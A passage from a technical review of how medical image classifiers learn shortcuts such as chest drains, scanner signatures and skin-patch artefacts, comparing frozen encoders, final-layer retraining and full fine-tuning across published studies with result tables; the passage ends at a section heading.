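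| Fixed square | 0.53 (1.00) | 0.64 (0.66) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.76 (0.02) |
| Random square | 0.55 (0.99) | 0.68 (0.42) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.75 (0.02) |

A gap of 1.00 means the network detected every collapsed lung that came with the shortcut and none that came without it, which is direct evidence that it relied on the shortcut. Guidance in the middle layers removed nearly all of the gap for the squares and most of it for noise.

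Ordinary training used no clean images, so its poor results partly reflect a lack of information. Comparing layer guidance with output-only guidance is fairer, because both students learned from a teacher trained on clean images. This comparison suggests that a network can still build its features around the shortcut when only its output is corrected. Guiding five randomly chosen layers in each pass worked about as well as guiding all 17.

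AUROC for the fixed square also depended on the teacher, dropping from 0.75 to 0.66 when the teacher was pretrained only on ImageNet. Results improved as the clean set for the specialist grew from 5% to 20% of the data. The method needs no shortcut labels for the student's images, but someone must still assemble a set of patients free of the shortcut.

A network can learn features of a disease and still rely on a shortcut. The ordinary network trained with random squares scored 0.55 when squares were present but uninformative, and 0.70 on images with no squares. It had learned something about collapsed lungs, but relied on the squares when they were present. The network trained with noise scored only 0.49 on clean images, so there is no sign that it had learned to recognise the disease. Retraining the final layer on balanced data could therefore use much more information about the disease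 in the first network than in the second.

### What depth implies for freezing

Partial fine-tuning often trains only the later layers. If a drain or text marker behaves like Boland and colleagues' squares, these are the layers that would learn to detect it. Freezing the whole encoder prevents them from learning to do so, although pretraining may already have produced such a detector.

Freezing early layers does not keep out a diffuse shortcut, such as a scanner's noise, if those layers already encode it. Any later layers that remain trainable can learn to amplify it. If the whole encoder is frozen, the risk depends on how much of the noise signal remains in its final features.

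These are inferences, because Boland and colleagues trained every layer of their student networks and did not test freezing different parts of a network. Jabbour and colleagues' 2020 experiment is still the more direct evidence. Accuracy in that experiment generally fell as they unfroze more blocks from the top down.

### Probes in a frozen MedCLIP encoder

Pedersen and colleagues applied the same method to real shortcuts. They trained one probe on each of the 16 blocks of MedCLIP's frozen ResNet-50 and a 17th on its averaged output. On NIH X-rays, the probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 for the rest. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the probes were more confident when a drain was present.

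The researchers see this as the late pattern expected of a localised shortcut. But confidence rose for patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, so block 13 may be where the collapse itself becomes recognisable. The difference among healthy lungs is also ambiguous, because the measure doesn't show whether the probe favoured a collapsed or a healthy lung. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a confidence of 0.3, so greater confidence could mean that the drain led the probe to predict a collapse wrongly or that the probe predicted a healthy lung more strongly.

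Differences in class balance also make these curves hard to compare with those of Boland and colleagues. Their training data were half diseased, so an uninformed probe would predict 0.5 and have zero confidence. Only 3.1% of the NIH training images showed a collapsed lung, so a probe that predicted this rate for every image would have a confidence of 0.47, higher than any of the groups reached. The low early values may therefore be due more to how the probes were fitted than to information missing from the encoder.

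For collapsed lungs in PadChest, confidence jumped at block 3, as it might for a diffuse shortcut such as scanner noise. But the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of the two scanner manufacturers, and that manufacturer's images also carry an "R" marker. Pedersen and colleagues conclude they cannot tell a diffuse shortcut from a localised one. For enlarged hearts, where each manufacturer had more than 900 positive test images, they saw no pattern that resembled a shortcut. The study's probes predicted only the diagnosis. Training a probe to detect drains would have shown more directly where the encoder represents them.

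### Misleading probe results

A probe can fail to detect a feature that the network encodes. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) made small local changes to X-rays and tried to detect them in five frozen foundation models. Probes on each model's summary features performed near chance, but in every such case, probes on the features of the altered patches reached an AUROC of at least 0.99.

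The models had encoded the changes, but a linear probe could not recover them from the summary. A final layer trained on that summary would probably be unable to exploit a small text marker or detect a small lesion. If a hospital instead trained its classifier on the patch features from the same frozen encoder, the classifier could pick up both.

A successful probe can also mislead, as *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining (2026)* argues for brain MRI models. Even an untrained network passes on differences between images, so identifying the scanning site with a probe does not show that pretraining taught the network to represent the site, let alone that a diagnosis depends on it.

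Patients or samples may also differ between sites, and a probe can then identify the site from those biological differences. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used 79 images of each cell type from each of four scanners to rule this out for blood cells. The frozen features still separated the scanners at least as well as the cell types.

In that study, final layers trained on one set of scanner data also performed much worse on others. But if all the training images come from one scanner, the scanner cannot predict the label, so the final layer cannot learn a scanner shortcut. It can still fail on images from a new scanner if that scanner shifts the features across the decision boundary, and freezing does not prevent this.

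### Hospital signatures in pathology features

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that the features of pathology foundation models identify a slide's hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. It also describes a model that used this hospital signature as a shortcut and confidently mislabelled malignant tissue. The underlying benchmark paper by Kömen and colleagues, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), tests the robustness of features and model outputs separately.

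That distinction matters because removing hospital information does not always improve a diagnosis. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) subtracted each hospital's average features from those of its stomach tissue slides. A classifier that compared each slide with its nearest neighbours then identified the hospital for 71% of slides, down from 91%. Always choosing the most common hospital would have been right for 52%. Whitening the features reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 57% and 59% but did not improve the diagnosis further, so the additional information it removed was encoded in the features but apparently irrelevant to the task.

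Correcting for differences between medical centres can also make a model less robust. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied the correlation between centre and diagnosis and applied ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts the average and spread of each centre's features. With frozen features from the CONCH encoder and one type of slide-level model, ComBat raised the robustness score from 66.2 to 74.0 on lymph node slides but lowered it from 90.5 to 86.1 on breast cancer slides.

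Subtracting each hospital's average from a feature can remove signs of disease. Suppose a feature is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise, and 80% of slides at hospital A show cancer but only 20% at hospital B. The hospital averages are then 0.8 and 0.2. After the subtraction, a cancer slide from A has the value 0.2 and a healthy slide from B has −0.2. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, although the original feature contained no hospital signature.

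### Learning what to remove

Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trains a small adapter on top of a frozen encoder. One classifier predicts the disease from the adapter's output and another predicts the hospital. The hospital classifier learns in the usual way, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient that it passes back. In effect, the adapter minimises

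disease loss − λ × hospital loss

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The adapter keeps features that help with the disease and suppresses those that reveal the hospital.

Zhang reports that hospitals became much harder to identify, while disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on data outside the training domain. An earlier version, *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification* (2025), describes measuring hospital bias with a small neural network, which can find non-linear traces that a linear probe would miss. However, traces may remain even when a classifier fails to identify the hospital.

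*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* instead uses iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict site and removes the directions that the classifier uses. A non-linear classifier might still recover the site afterwards. This may matter little when only the final layer is retrained, because that layer is also linear. But removing those directions also removes any information about disease that lies along them.

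### Training more layers without more shortcut learning

These methods leave the encoder frozen. Filiot and colleagues instead fine-tuned it, which raised the scores of all ten of their models on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index. To find out how thoroughly fine-tuning had changed the encoders, they used 480 tissue samples, each digitised on five scanners. The test was to match a small tile from one scan to the same piece of tissue in the other scans by comparing features.

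In the original version of H-Optimus-0, one of the ten models, this matching worked well only in the last few transformer blocks. After fine-tuning, the model reached the same quality about eight blocks earlier. At the final block, mean average precision, which is 1 when all correct matches rank first, rose from 0.91 to about 0.99. The paper does not state the loss or which layers were trained, but the improvement in the middle blocks means training changed layers well below the last one.

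Filiot and colleagues argue that corrections to the output features are too shallow to remove scanner differences completely. Their plots give some reason to doubt this, because the features from different scanners looked like shifted copies of one another, and subtracting each scanner's average could largely align them. The researchers did not repeat the matching test with features corrected this way.

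The results contradict the idea that updating more layers necessarily strengthens a spurious feature. But the robustness index measures what a model encodes, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly measure how well the model diagnoses at a new hospital. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) examine this more closely in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*. They fine-tuned pathology models with a loss that penalises differences between feature distributions, and report consistently better results at other hospitals, even without data from the target hospital. These gains could have causes other than a weaker shortcut.

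Boland and colleagues' student networks are the clearest evidence that a network need not rely heavily on a shortcut when every layer is trainable. The shortcut matched the diagnosis perfectly, yet guidance from the teacher network cut the sensitivity gap from 1.00 to 0.08 for the fixed square. Jabbour and colleagues also trained every layer, but with only the skewed labels, and their networks did worse than those with frozen encoders. The number of trainable layers limits how far a network can change, while the data and the loss determine whether it changes towards the shortcut or away from it. For a hospital with only skewed labels and no clean subset, freezing remains the more cautious choice.

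## Retraining the final layer on balanced data

A hospital that has fine-tuned a network on skewed data can keep the encoder and retrain only the final layer on balanced data, if the encoder still holds usable core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that it often does.

### Deep feature reweighting

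Their method, deep feature reweighting, has two stages:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way. This stage needs no record of the spurious attribute.
2. Discard the final layer, freeze the encoder, and fit a new final layer on a small set in which every combination of class and spurious attribute is equally common.

To build the balanced set, the researchers took validation images that the network had not trained on. They kept every image from the smallest group and discarded images from the others until all groups were the same size. The new layer is a logistic regression that minimises

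average loss on the balanced set + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Penalising the absolute size of each weight, rather than its square, sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when the balanced set is small relative to the number of features. The researchers had to tune only the penalty strength λ, which they chose using half of the validation data. They then repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights, which let them use more of the images.

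The second stage should use images that the network has not been trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images worked significantly worse, perhaps because the network had partly memorised the few exceptions to the shortcut. They also advise discarding surplus images from the common groups rather than sampling repeatedly from the rare ones, which was less effective in earlier experiments.

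The table gives their 2022 results. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Group DRO, a leading method at the time, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, Group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, reweighting |
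|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Reweighting roughly matched Group DRO on three of the four datasets, although Group DRO needs the spurious attribute for every training image. Average accuracy fell on all four, but the averages weight each group by its share of the skewed training data, which favours a model that uses the shortcut.

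### Evidence that ordinary training learns core features

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the fault lies mainly in how the final layer weights the features, not in the features themselves. In one test, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as the second, even though backgrounds misled it on ordinary images.

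This network started from ImageNet weights, so its bird features may have come from pretraining. In Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, an ImageNet encoder with no further training did nearly as well as one trained on the skewed data.

Another experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that was harder to classify in the bottom half. The bottom object determined the label. The pairs of bottom objects were the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

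At 95% and 99%, a logistic regression fitted to balanced data recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but the regression still did well for digits and clothing. It failed for cars and trucks, where the core feature was much more complex than the shortcut.

The success with clothing is weaker evidence than it seems. As a check, the researchers trained a network only on the top digits and then fitted a new final layer for the harder task. It reached 92.1% for clothing, comparable to the network trained on the full images at 100% correlation, so general features for edges and shapes seem to have been enough. For the digits 7 and 9, the same check gave 92.5%, compared with 99% for the network trained on the full images, so the full-image network had learned something about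 the core feature during skewed training.

Subtle signs of disease may resemble the cars and trucks more than the digits. Boland and colleagues' network trained with noise could be an example. A few patients who don't fit the correlation may therefore be useful in the first stage too, because training on them pushes the encoder to learn signs of the disease.

Even when an encoder holds the right features, a new final layer may not be able to use them fully. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. Retraining the final layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0% on test images where shape and texture conflict. Training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%, although that network was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

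### Skin lesions with coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign in images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured patches appeared on the skin in 46% of the 14,445 benign training images and in none of the 1,914 malignant ones.

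There were no real images of a malignant lesion beside a patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The balanced set used to retrain the final layer had 240 images, 60 in each group. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Ordinary training | After final-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
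| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| All | 90.12% | 87.43% |

Le and colleagues treat malignant lesions without a patch as the worst group both before and after retraining, and accuracy in that group rose by 21 points. Worst-group accuracy usually means the accuracy of whichever group scores lowest at each measurement, and by that definition it rose by 13 points, from 64.38% to 77.72%. After retraining, the lowest-scoring group was benign lesions without a patch, and the model misclassified more than a fifth of them as malignant.

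Much of this change may be unrelated to the patches. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set. This difference alone multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 7.5 for the same features, so the retrained model should detect more cancers and raise more false alarms even if it never used the patches. Among lesions without a patch, the mean of the accuracies for malignant and benign lesions rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

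Le and colleagues' results on Waterbirds look more like the effect of a weakened shortcut. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose from 72.86% to 92.55% for waterbirds and from 86.49% to 91.33% for landbirds, while accuracy on matching backgrounds fell slightly for both.

Another problem is that the network may not have responded to pasted patches as it did to real ones. Before retraining, it did no worse on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one, although a network that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse.

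In the balanced set, every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted and every patch on a benign lesion was real. A final layer that could distinguish pasted patches from real ones could classify every patched image correctly without using the lesion. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 points for benign lesions, so retraining may have replaced one shortcut with another. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well would test this.

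### Core, spurious and mixed features

Le and colleagues also found that retraining reduced an average of 96% of the new layer's weights to zero for skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. They interpret this as the removal of irrelevant features, but the size of the balanced set could explain much of it. With 240 images, a regression with this penalty can generally keep no more than 240 of the ResNet50 encoder's 2,048 features, so at least 88% of the weights would be zero whatever the features represented.

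The researchers then mapped where in the image individual features responded. They describe three kinds, which they call neurons:

- Spurious-only neurons respond to the patch, or to irrelevant areas such as the image border. The researchers found these among the features with zero weight.
- Core-only neurons respond to the lesion, even when a patch is present. Some of these had large weights after retraining.
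- Mixed neurons respond to the lesion when it appears alone, but to the patch when there is one. The new layer kept some of these too.

Mixed neurons limit what a new final layer can achieve. If a feature were the sum of a lesion signal and a patch signal, the layer could recover the lesion signal by subtracting a feature that responds only to the patch. It cannot do this if the lesion signal disappears from the mixed feature whenever a patch is present.

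Le and colleagues show examples of each kind but do not count them, so the importance of mixed neurons is unknown. They also warn that activation maps can be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets.

### Demographic gaps in chest X-ray models

Some clinical researchers have retrained the final layer to reduce differences in accuracy between groups of patients. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) extended their group's earlier study from one condition, fluid around the lungs, to four. They froze a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert, compressed its 1,024 features, and replaced the final layer with XGBoost, a classifier that adds the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

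Unlike deep feature reweighting, this method uses a nonlinear classifier, and its basic version does not require a balanced training set. The researchers chose the classifier's settings using a score that increases with overall performance and decreases with the gaps between patients of different sex, age and race, so they needed these attributes for the validation patients.

The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model finds most cases with few false alarms. The original network had an average AUPRC gap of 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 between patients above and below 70, and 8.7 between racial groups. XGBoost reduced all three gaps while maintaining or improving overall performance. Logistic regression also did well for sex and age, but less well for race.

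Mottez and colleagues also compared XGBoost with methods that retrain the whole network, such as reweighting the training data or penalising features that reveal a patient's demographics. XGBoost reduced the gaps about as much or more, with much less computation. The largest reduction came from combining it with active learning, which repeatedly adds the training images whose predictions are least certain. This also held on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital.

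A model can perform equally well for two groups and still use group membership in its predictions, so these gaps don't measure shortcut learning. AUPRC also depends on how common a disease is. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart, so random predictions would give an AUPRC of about 0.18 for Black patients and 0.12 for White patients. Part of the measured gap may reflect this difference in prevalence.

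Missed diagnoses are easier to interpret. Among women with fluid around the lungs, the largest difference between racial groups in the share of cases missed fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The model missed fewer cases in White and Black women but slightly more in Asian women (13.9%, up from 13.6%). The researchers give no confidence intervals for these changes. They report choosing thresholds to detect more than 95% of cases, but the model missed 14% to 16%.

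The benefit may not extend to newer encoders. Mottez and colleagues got similar results with a ResNet-50, an older design of the same general type. But in a student report, *Lightweight Model Adaptation for Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning Models*, Mottez also tried two medical foundation models, RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight, and found no clear pattern. With MedImageInsight on CheXpert, retraining narrowed the gap for age but widened the gaps for sex and race.

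### Penalising reliance on chest drains

When the available training data are completely skewed, another option is to train the final layer to avoid a specified feature. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this for collapsed lungs in CheXpert in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their 1,152 training X-rays came from 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain and 576 with neither. They trained only a linear final layer on frozen features from RAD-DINO.

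First, they took 600 other X-rays, with equal numbers for each combination of collapsed lung and drain, and averaged the features of the images with a drain and of those without. The difference between these averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. Because collapsed lungs are equally common on both sides, the direction should reflect the drain and not the disease. In its simplest form, training then minimises

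loss on the diagnosis + λ(w·v)²

Here w·v is how much the model's score changes when the features move one unit along the drain direction. In the earlier two-feature example, the penalty would apply only to the weight on the spurious feature.

Training the final layer in the ordinary way gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, so freezing the encoder was not enough to prevent the shortcut. Training the same layer on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and the penalties closed most of that gap. But 56.0% is little better than guessing, so balancing the data did not produce a good classifier for every group. The frozen features may lack information about collapsed lungs, or the training set may be too small.

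Fel and colleagues also tried to find the shortcut without drain labels. They broke the encoder's output into thousands of simpler features and had a language model rate 120 of them by how likely they were to mark a tube or another spurious cue. Directions built from the highest-rated features sometimes matched or exceeded the result for balanced data.

That comparison is imprecise because the test set had only 25 patients per group. The researchers also used drain labels, both to balance the 600 X-rays used to build the directions and to choose the settings on 100 validation patients. A hospital with 600 such X-rays could also use them for deep feature reweighting.

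### Missing group labels

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods that compete with deep feature reweighting also need labels for the spurious attribute, at least to choose their settings. They argue that anyone who has these labels should also use them for training.

Follow-up work by Qiu and colleagues (2023) reduces the need for labels. Their method holds out some training images at random, finds those on which the first network has a high loss, and gives them more weight when retraining the final layer. The shortcut often fails on these images. In clinical data, however, patients whose recorded diagnosis is wrong would also have high losses, and giving them more weight could do harm.

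A hospital could instead label the spurious attribute in a few images and estimate it in the rest. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) annotated 20 images that had the attribute and 20 that did not. They averaged the frozen features of each set, then labeled every other image according to which average its features more closely resembled. The estimated labels had an AUROC of 0.973 for medical devices in CheXpert but 0.809 for rulers in ISIC 2020, a later collection of skin images.

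They used these labels in a simple test with the frozen encoder of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They fitted one ordinary logistic regression and another that gave rare groups more weight.

| Data and weighting | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, unweighted | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| CheXpert, weighted | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
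| ISIC 2020, unweighted | 0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| ISIC 2020, weighted | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |

On CheXpert, the weighting improved every measure. Because the encoder and the images stayed the same, this is good evidence that the final layer had relied on devices and that estimated labels were accurate enough to correct it. The result is better than Fel and colleagues' 56.0% for a similar task. However, Nadir and colleagues had about 34,000 X-rays for fitting, and they compared X-rays of collapsed lungs only with X-rays that had no findings, which is probably easier.

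The gain on ISIC 2020 is less informative. The unweighted model's accuracy was 98.2%, exactly the share of test images that show benign lesions, so the model probably classified almost every lesion as benign. If so, its worst-group accuracy of 0% reflects the rarity of cancer, not reliance on rulers. Weighting corrected for that imbalance, but AUROC fell slightly.

Deep feature reweighting itself did worse in the same study, with a worst-group accuracy of 58.6% on CheXpert and 26.9% on ISIC 2020. But it also used a different encoder, a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained on each skewed dataset, and a different procedure for estimating the labels. The lower scores could therefore come from the encoder, the labels or the method.

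SpurCon, the researchers' own method, trains a small network between the frozen encoder and the final layer. The network makes the features of images with the same diagnosis more similar, especially when the images come from the same patient and differ in the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose to 73.0% on CheXpert and 65.0% on ISIC 2020.

The researchers corrupted some labels on ISIC 2020 to test how much label errors matter. With 10% of the estimated labels flipped, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.8%. With 20% flipped, it fell to 54.7%, below that of the weighted logistic regression with its original labels. Mistakes in the initial annotations did less damage, since averaging over 20 images reduces their effect. The worst-group figures are rough because only 27 test images show a malignant lesion with a ruler.

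## When training only the final layer costs accuracy

If the frozen encoder leaves out a sign of disease, retraining the final layer cannot recover it, even on perfectly balanced data. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) appear to have run into this problem in *Classification of cystoid macular edema status from retinal vasculitis fluorescein angiography images*, where they adapted a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to detect fluid build-up in the central retina. Their patients had a rare inflammation of the retinal blood vessels, so the dataset contained only 207 angiograms (images taken after an injection of fluorescent dye) from 117 people.

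| Layers trained | Mean validation AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.597 |
| Last block and final layer | 0.796 |
| Last two blocks and final layer | 0.805 |
| All layers | 0.797 |

Unfreezing the last of the network's four blocks raised AUROC by 0.2, and unfreezing the rest added almost nothing.

Each row of the table averages 36 of the 144 settings searched, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. The lowest rate probably hurts final-layer-only training the most. With about 70 training patients, batches of eight and at most 30 passes through the data, that rate can change each weight by only about 0.003, roughly a tenth of the usual size of a random starting weight in a layer with 512 inputs.

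Slow training cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy, though. Wang and colleagues ran the search on five overlapping groups of patients, and the best setting for each group involved training at least the last block.

The researchers give no held-out result for retraining only the final layer, so the size of the loss for new patients is unknown. They also call the comparison of layers exploratory. The winning settings averaged 0.910 on the validation data used to choose them, but the whole procedure scored only 0.708 on held-out patients.

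### Similarity between source and target

The frozen features may have done so badly because photographs have little in common with angiograms. In *Deep Transfer Learning for the Multilabel Classification of Chest X-ray Images*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether freezing lowers accuracy less when the source images are more like the target images. Their target dataset was 1,630 chest X-rays from a hospital in Taiwan, labelled with seven kinds of abnormality. They started ResNet50 networks from ImageNet weights or from weights learned on the NIH chest X-rays, and froze the first 10, 22, 40 or 49 layers. Freezing 49 leaves only the final layer to train.

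With X-ray pretraining, freezing more layers usually raised accuracy but somewhat lowered AUROC. With ImageNet pretraining, freezing more layers lowered both by negligible amounts. Huang and colleagues conclude that more layers can stay frozen when the pretraining data resembles the target data.

That conclusion relies on accuracy, which is a poor measure here. Most of the images were free of disease, so a network could miss rare abnormalities and still be accurate. Freezing seems to have lowered AUROC more with X-ray pretraining than with ImageNet pretraining, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Full fine-tuning gave considerably higher AUROC from every starting point. Even with the best number of frozen layers, AUROC was lower than for a network trained from scratch.

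Results from newer encoders support the idea more clearly. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared six medical encoders with two general ones. The researchers used 4,758 X-rays to detect collapsed lungs and 5,000 to detect enlarged hearts, with equal numbers of patients with and without each condition. The table gives AUROC with only the final layer trained, then with all layers trained.

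| Encoder | Pretraining | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | X-rays with disease labels | 0.964, 0.965 | 0.939, 0.940 |
| MedImageInsight | Medical images and text | 0.958, 0.959 | 0.945, 0.937 |
| CheXagent | X-rays and text | 0.954, 0.958 | 0.940, 0.939 |
| RAD-DINO | X-rays alone | 0.915, 0.924 | 0.922, 0.929 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images and text | 0.913, 0.916 | 0.932, 0.933 |
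| BiomedCLIP | Images and text from scientific articles | 0.877, 0.879 | 0.892, 0.908 |
| SigLIP2 | General images and text | 0.871, 0.895 | 0.866, 0.919 |
| DINOv2 | General images alone | 0.870, 0.869 | 0.842, 0.872 |

Training all layers raised AUROC by an average of 0.003 for the medical encoders and 0.027 for the general ones. Seven of the 16 changes were statistically significant, and six of those were gains. The other was a slight drop in MedImageInsight's performance at detecting enlarged hearts. Each of the seven has a p-value of 0.025, which is the Friedman test's result whenever the change is in the same direction in all five cross-validation folds. The p-value therefore shows that a change was consistent across folds, even if it was as small as BiomedCLIP's 0.002.

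Pretraining on a similar task may matter as much as pretraining on similar images. Ark+ was trained on public X-ray collections with disease labels that probably included both conditions. RAD-DINO was trained only on chest X-rays, without labels, and its frozen features were weaker. CheXagent's result for collapsed lungs is less informative because its pretraining data included the same dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that BiomedCLIP did poorly because it was trained on images from scientific articles, which are unusually clear examples, and because its encoder takes small, low-resolution images.

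The researchers in this study fine-tuned the encoder very lightly, using a learning rate of 0.0000001, a thousandth of the rate for the final layer, to avoid erasing what the encoder had learned in pretraining. A higher rate might have produced larger gains or larger losses. The safest conclusion is that a good medical encoder gains little from small adjustments when the task is to identify a common chest condition.

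### Amount of target data

Full fine-tuning estimates millions of weights, so one might expect its advantage over final-layer retraining to grow with the amount of target data. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024) provide a broad but imperfect test of this in *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification*. They adapted three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19) to eight tasks using eight strategies. The table averages their results over the three networks and gives AUROC as a percentage. Staged training fits the final layer first and then trains all layers.

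| Task and measure | Training images | All layers | Staged | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), AUROC | 64,540 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 81.3 |
| Melanoma (ISIC 2020), AUROC | 26,160 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 80.6 |
| Instruments in surgical video, AUROC | 7,980 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| Wrist X-rays, accuracy | 3,267 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Shoulder X-rays, accuracy | 2,694 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
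| Brain tumour MRI, accuracy | 2,522 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 92.1 |
| Upper-arm X-rays, accuracy | 587 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 78.2 |
| Breast tissue, accuracy | 360 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

Retraining only the final layer did worse on seven of the eight tasks, by 1.7 to 8.7 points. The loss was smallest for the smallest dataset, but it was as large for 587 upper-arm X-rays as for more than 64,000 chest X-rays. The measures differ between tasks, and the breast tissue test had only 40 images, so each image accounts for 2.5 points. The number of training images is at best a rough guide to the size of the loss when comparing different tasks.

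Melanoma detection was the exception. With ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, retraining only the final layer reached an AUROC of about 86%, compared with 71–74% for full fine-tuning. With VGG-19, full fine-tuning did better, reaching 83% compared with 70%. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, which left about 470 melanoma images for training, far fewer than the size of the dataset suggests.

Davila and colleagues suggest that training only the final layer may have reduced overfitting to the rare class. But another of their strategies, Auto-RGN, scored about 84% with the same two networks while training every layer. It gives each layer its own learning rate, in proportion to

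size of the layer's gradient / size of the layer's weights

The weak result for ordinary full fine-tuning may therefore be due more to its learning rates than to the number of layers trained. Auto-RGN is not a reliable remedy either, since on breast tissue it raised DenseNet-121's accuracy from 67.5% to 75.0% but lowered VGG-19's from 69.2% to 52.5%.

A fairer test varies the amount of data within one task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes such an experiment by Pai and colleagues (2024) with a foundation model for CT scans. With all the labelled data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 0.804 with full fine-tuning and 0.779 with a frozen encoder. When the researchers reduced the number of labels, full fine-tuning lost more accuracy than the frozen encoder did.

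Freezing layers can lower accuracy even when data are scarce, as the retinal angiograms show. With 512 features and about 70 training patients, even a final layer trained alone can overfit, and the frozen features may not include those needed for the prediction.

### Fine visual detail

An encoder's features can contain enough information to identify a disease but too little to locate it. Li and colleagues also tested their eight encoders on outlining the heart and the collapsed part of the lung, attaching the final layer to the features of individual image patches. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

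| Average over eight encoders | Final layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Collapsed part of the lung | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The heart is large and has a clear edge. A collapsed lung may show only as a thin line near the chest wall, and in this dataset the affected region covered an average of 1.3% of the image. A small error lowers the Dice score more when the region is small, so the low scores for collapsed lungs partly reflect the size of the region as well as the quality of the features. Still, a SegFormer network trained from scratch on the same task scored 0.478, which was better than the best frozen encoder (Ark+, at 0.433) and about equal to the best fine-tuned one (0.476).

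Taking features from a layer with smaller patches can recover detail without fine-tuning. With only the final layer trained, Ark+ scored 0.433 using features from a layer where each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, but 0.380 using features from a coarser layer where each patch covers 32 by 32. Fine-tuning hardly changed the score for the smaller patches (0.434). A hospital with a frozen encoder may therefore gain more by choosing which layer to take features from than by training more layers.

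A medical encoder that detects enlarged hearts well may still miss a disease that appears only as a small mark, because its summary features can lose small details, as the earlier probing experiments showed.

### Training some of the layers

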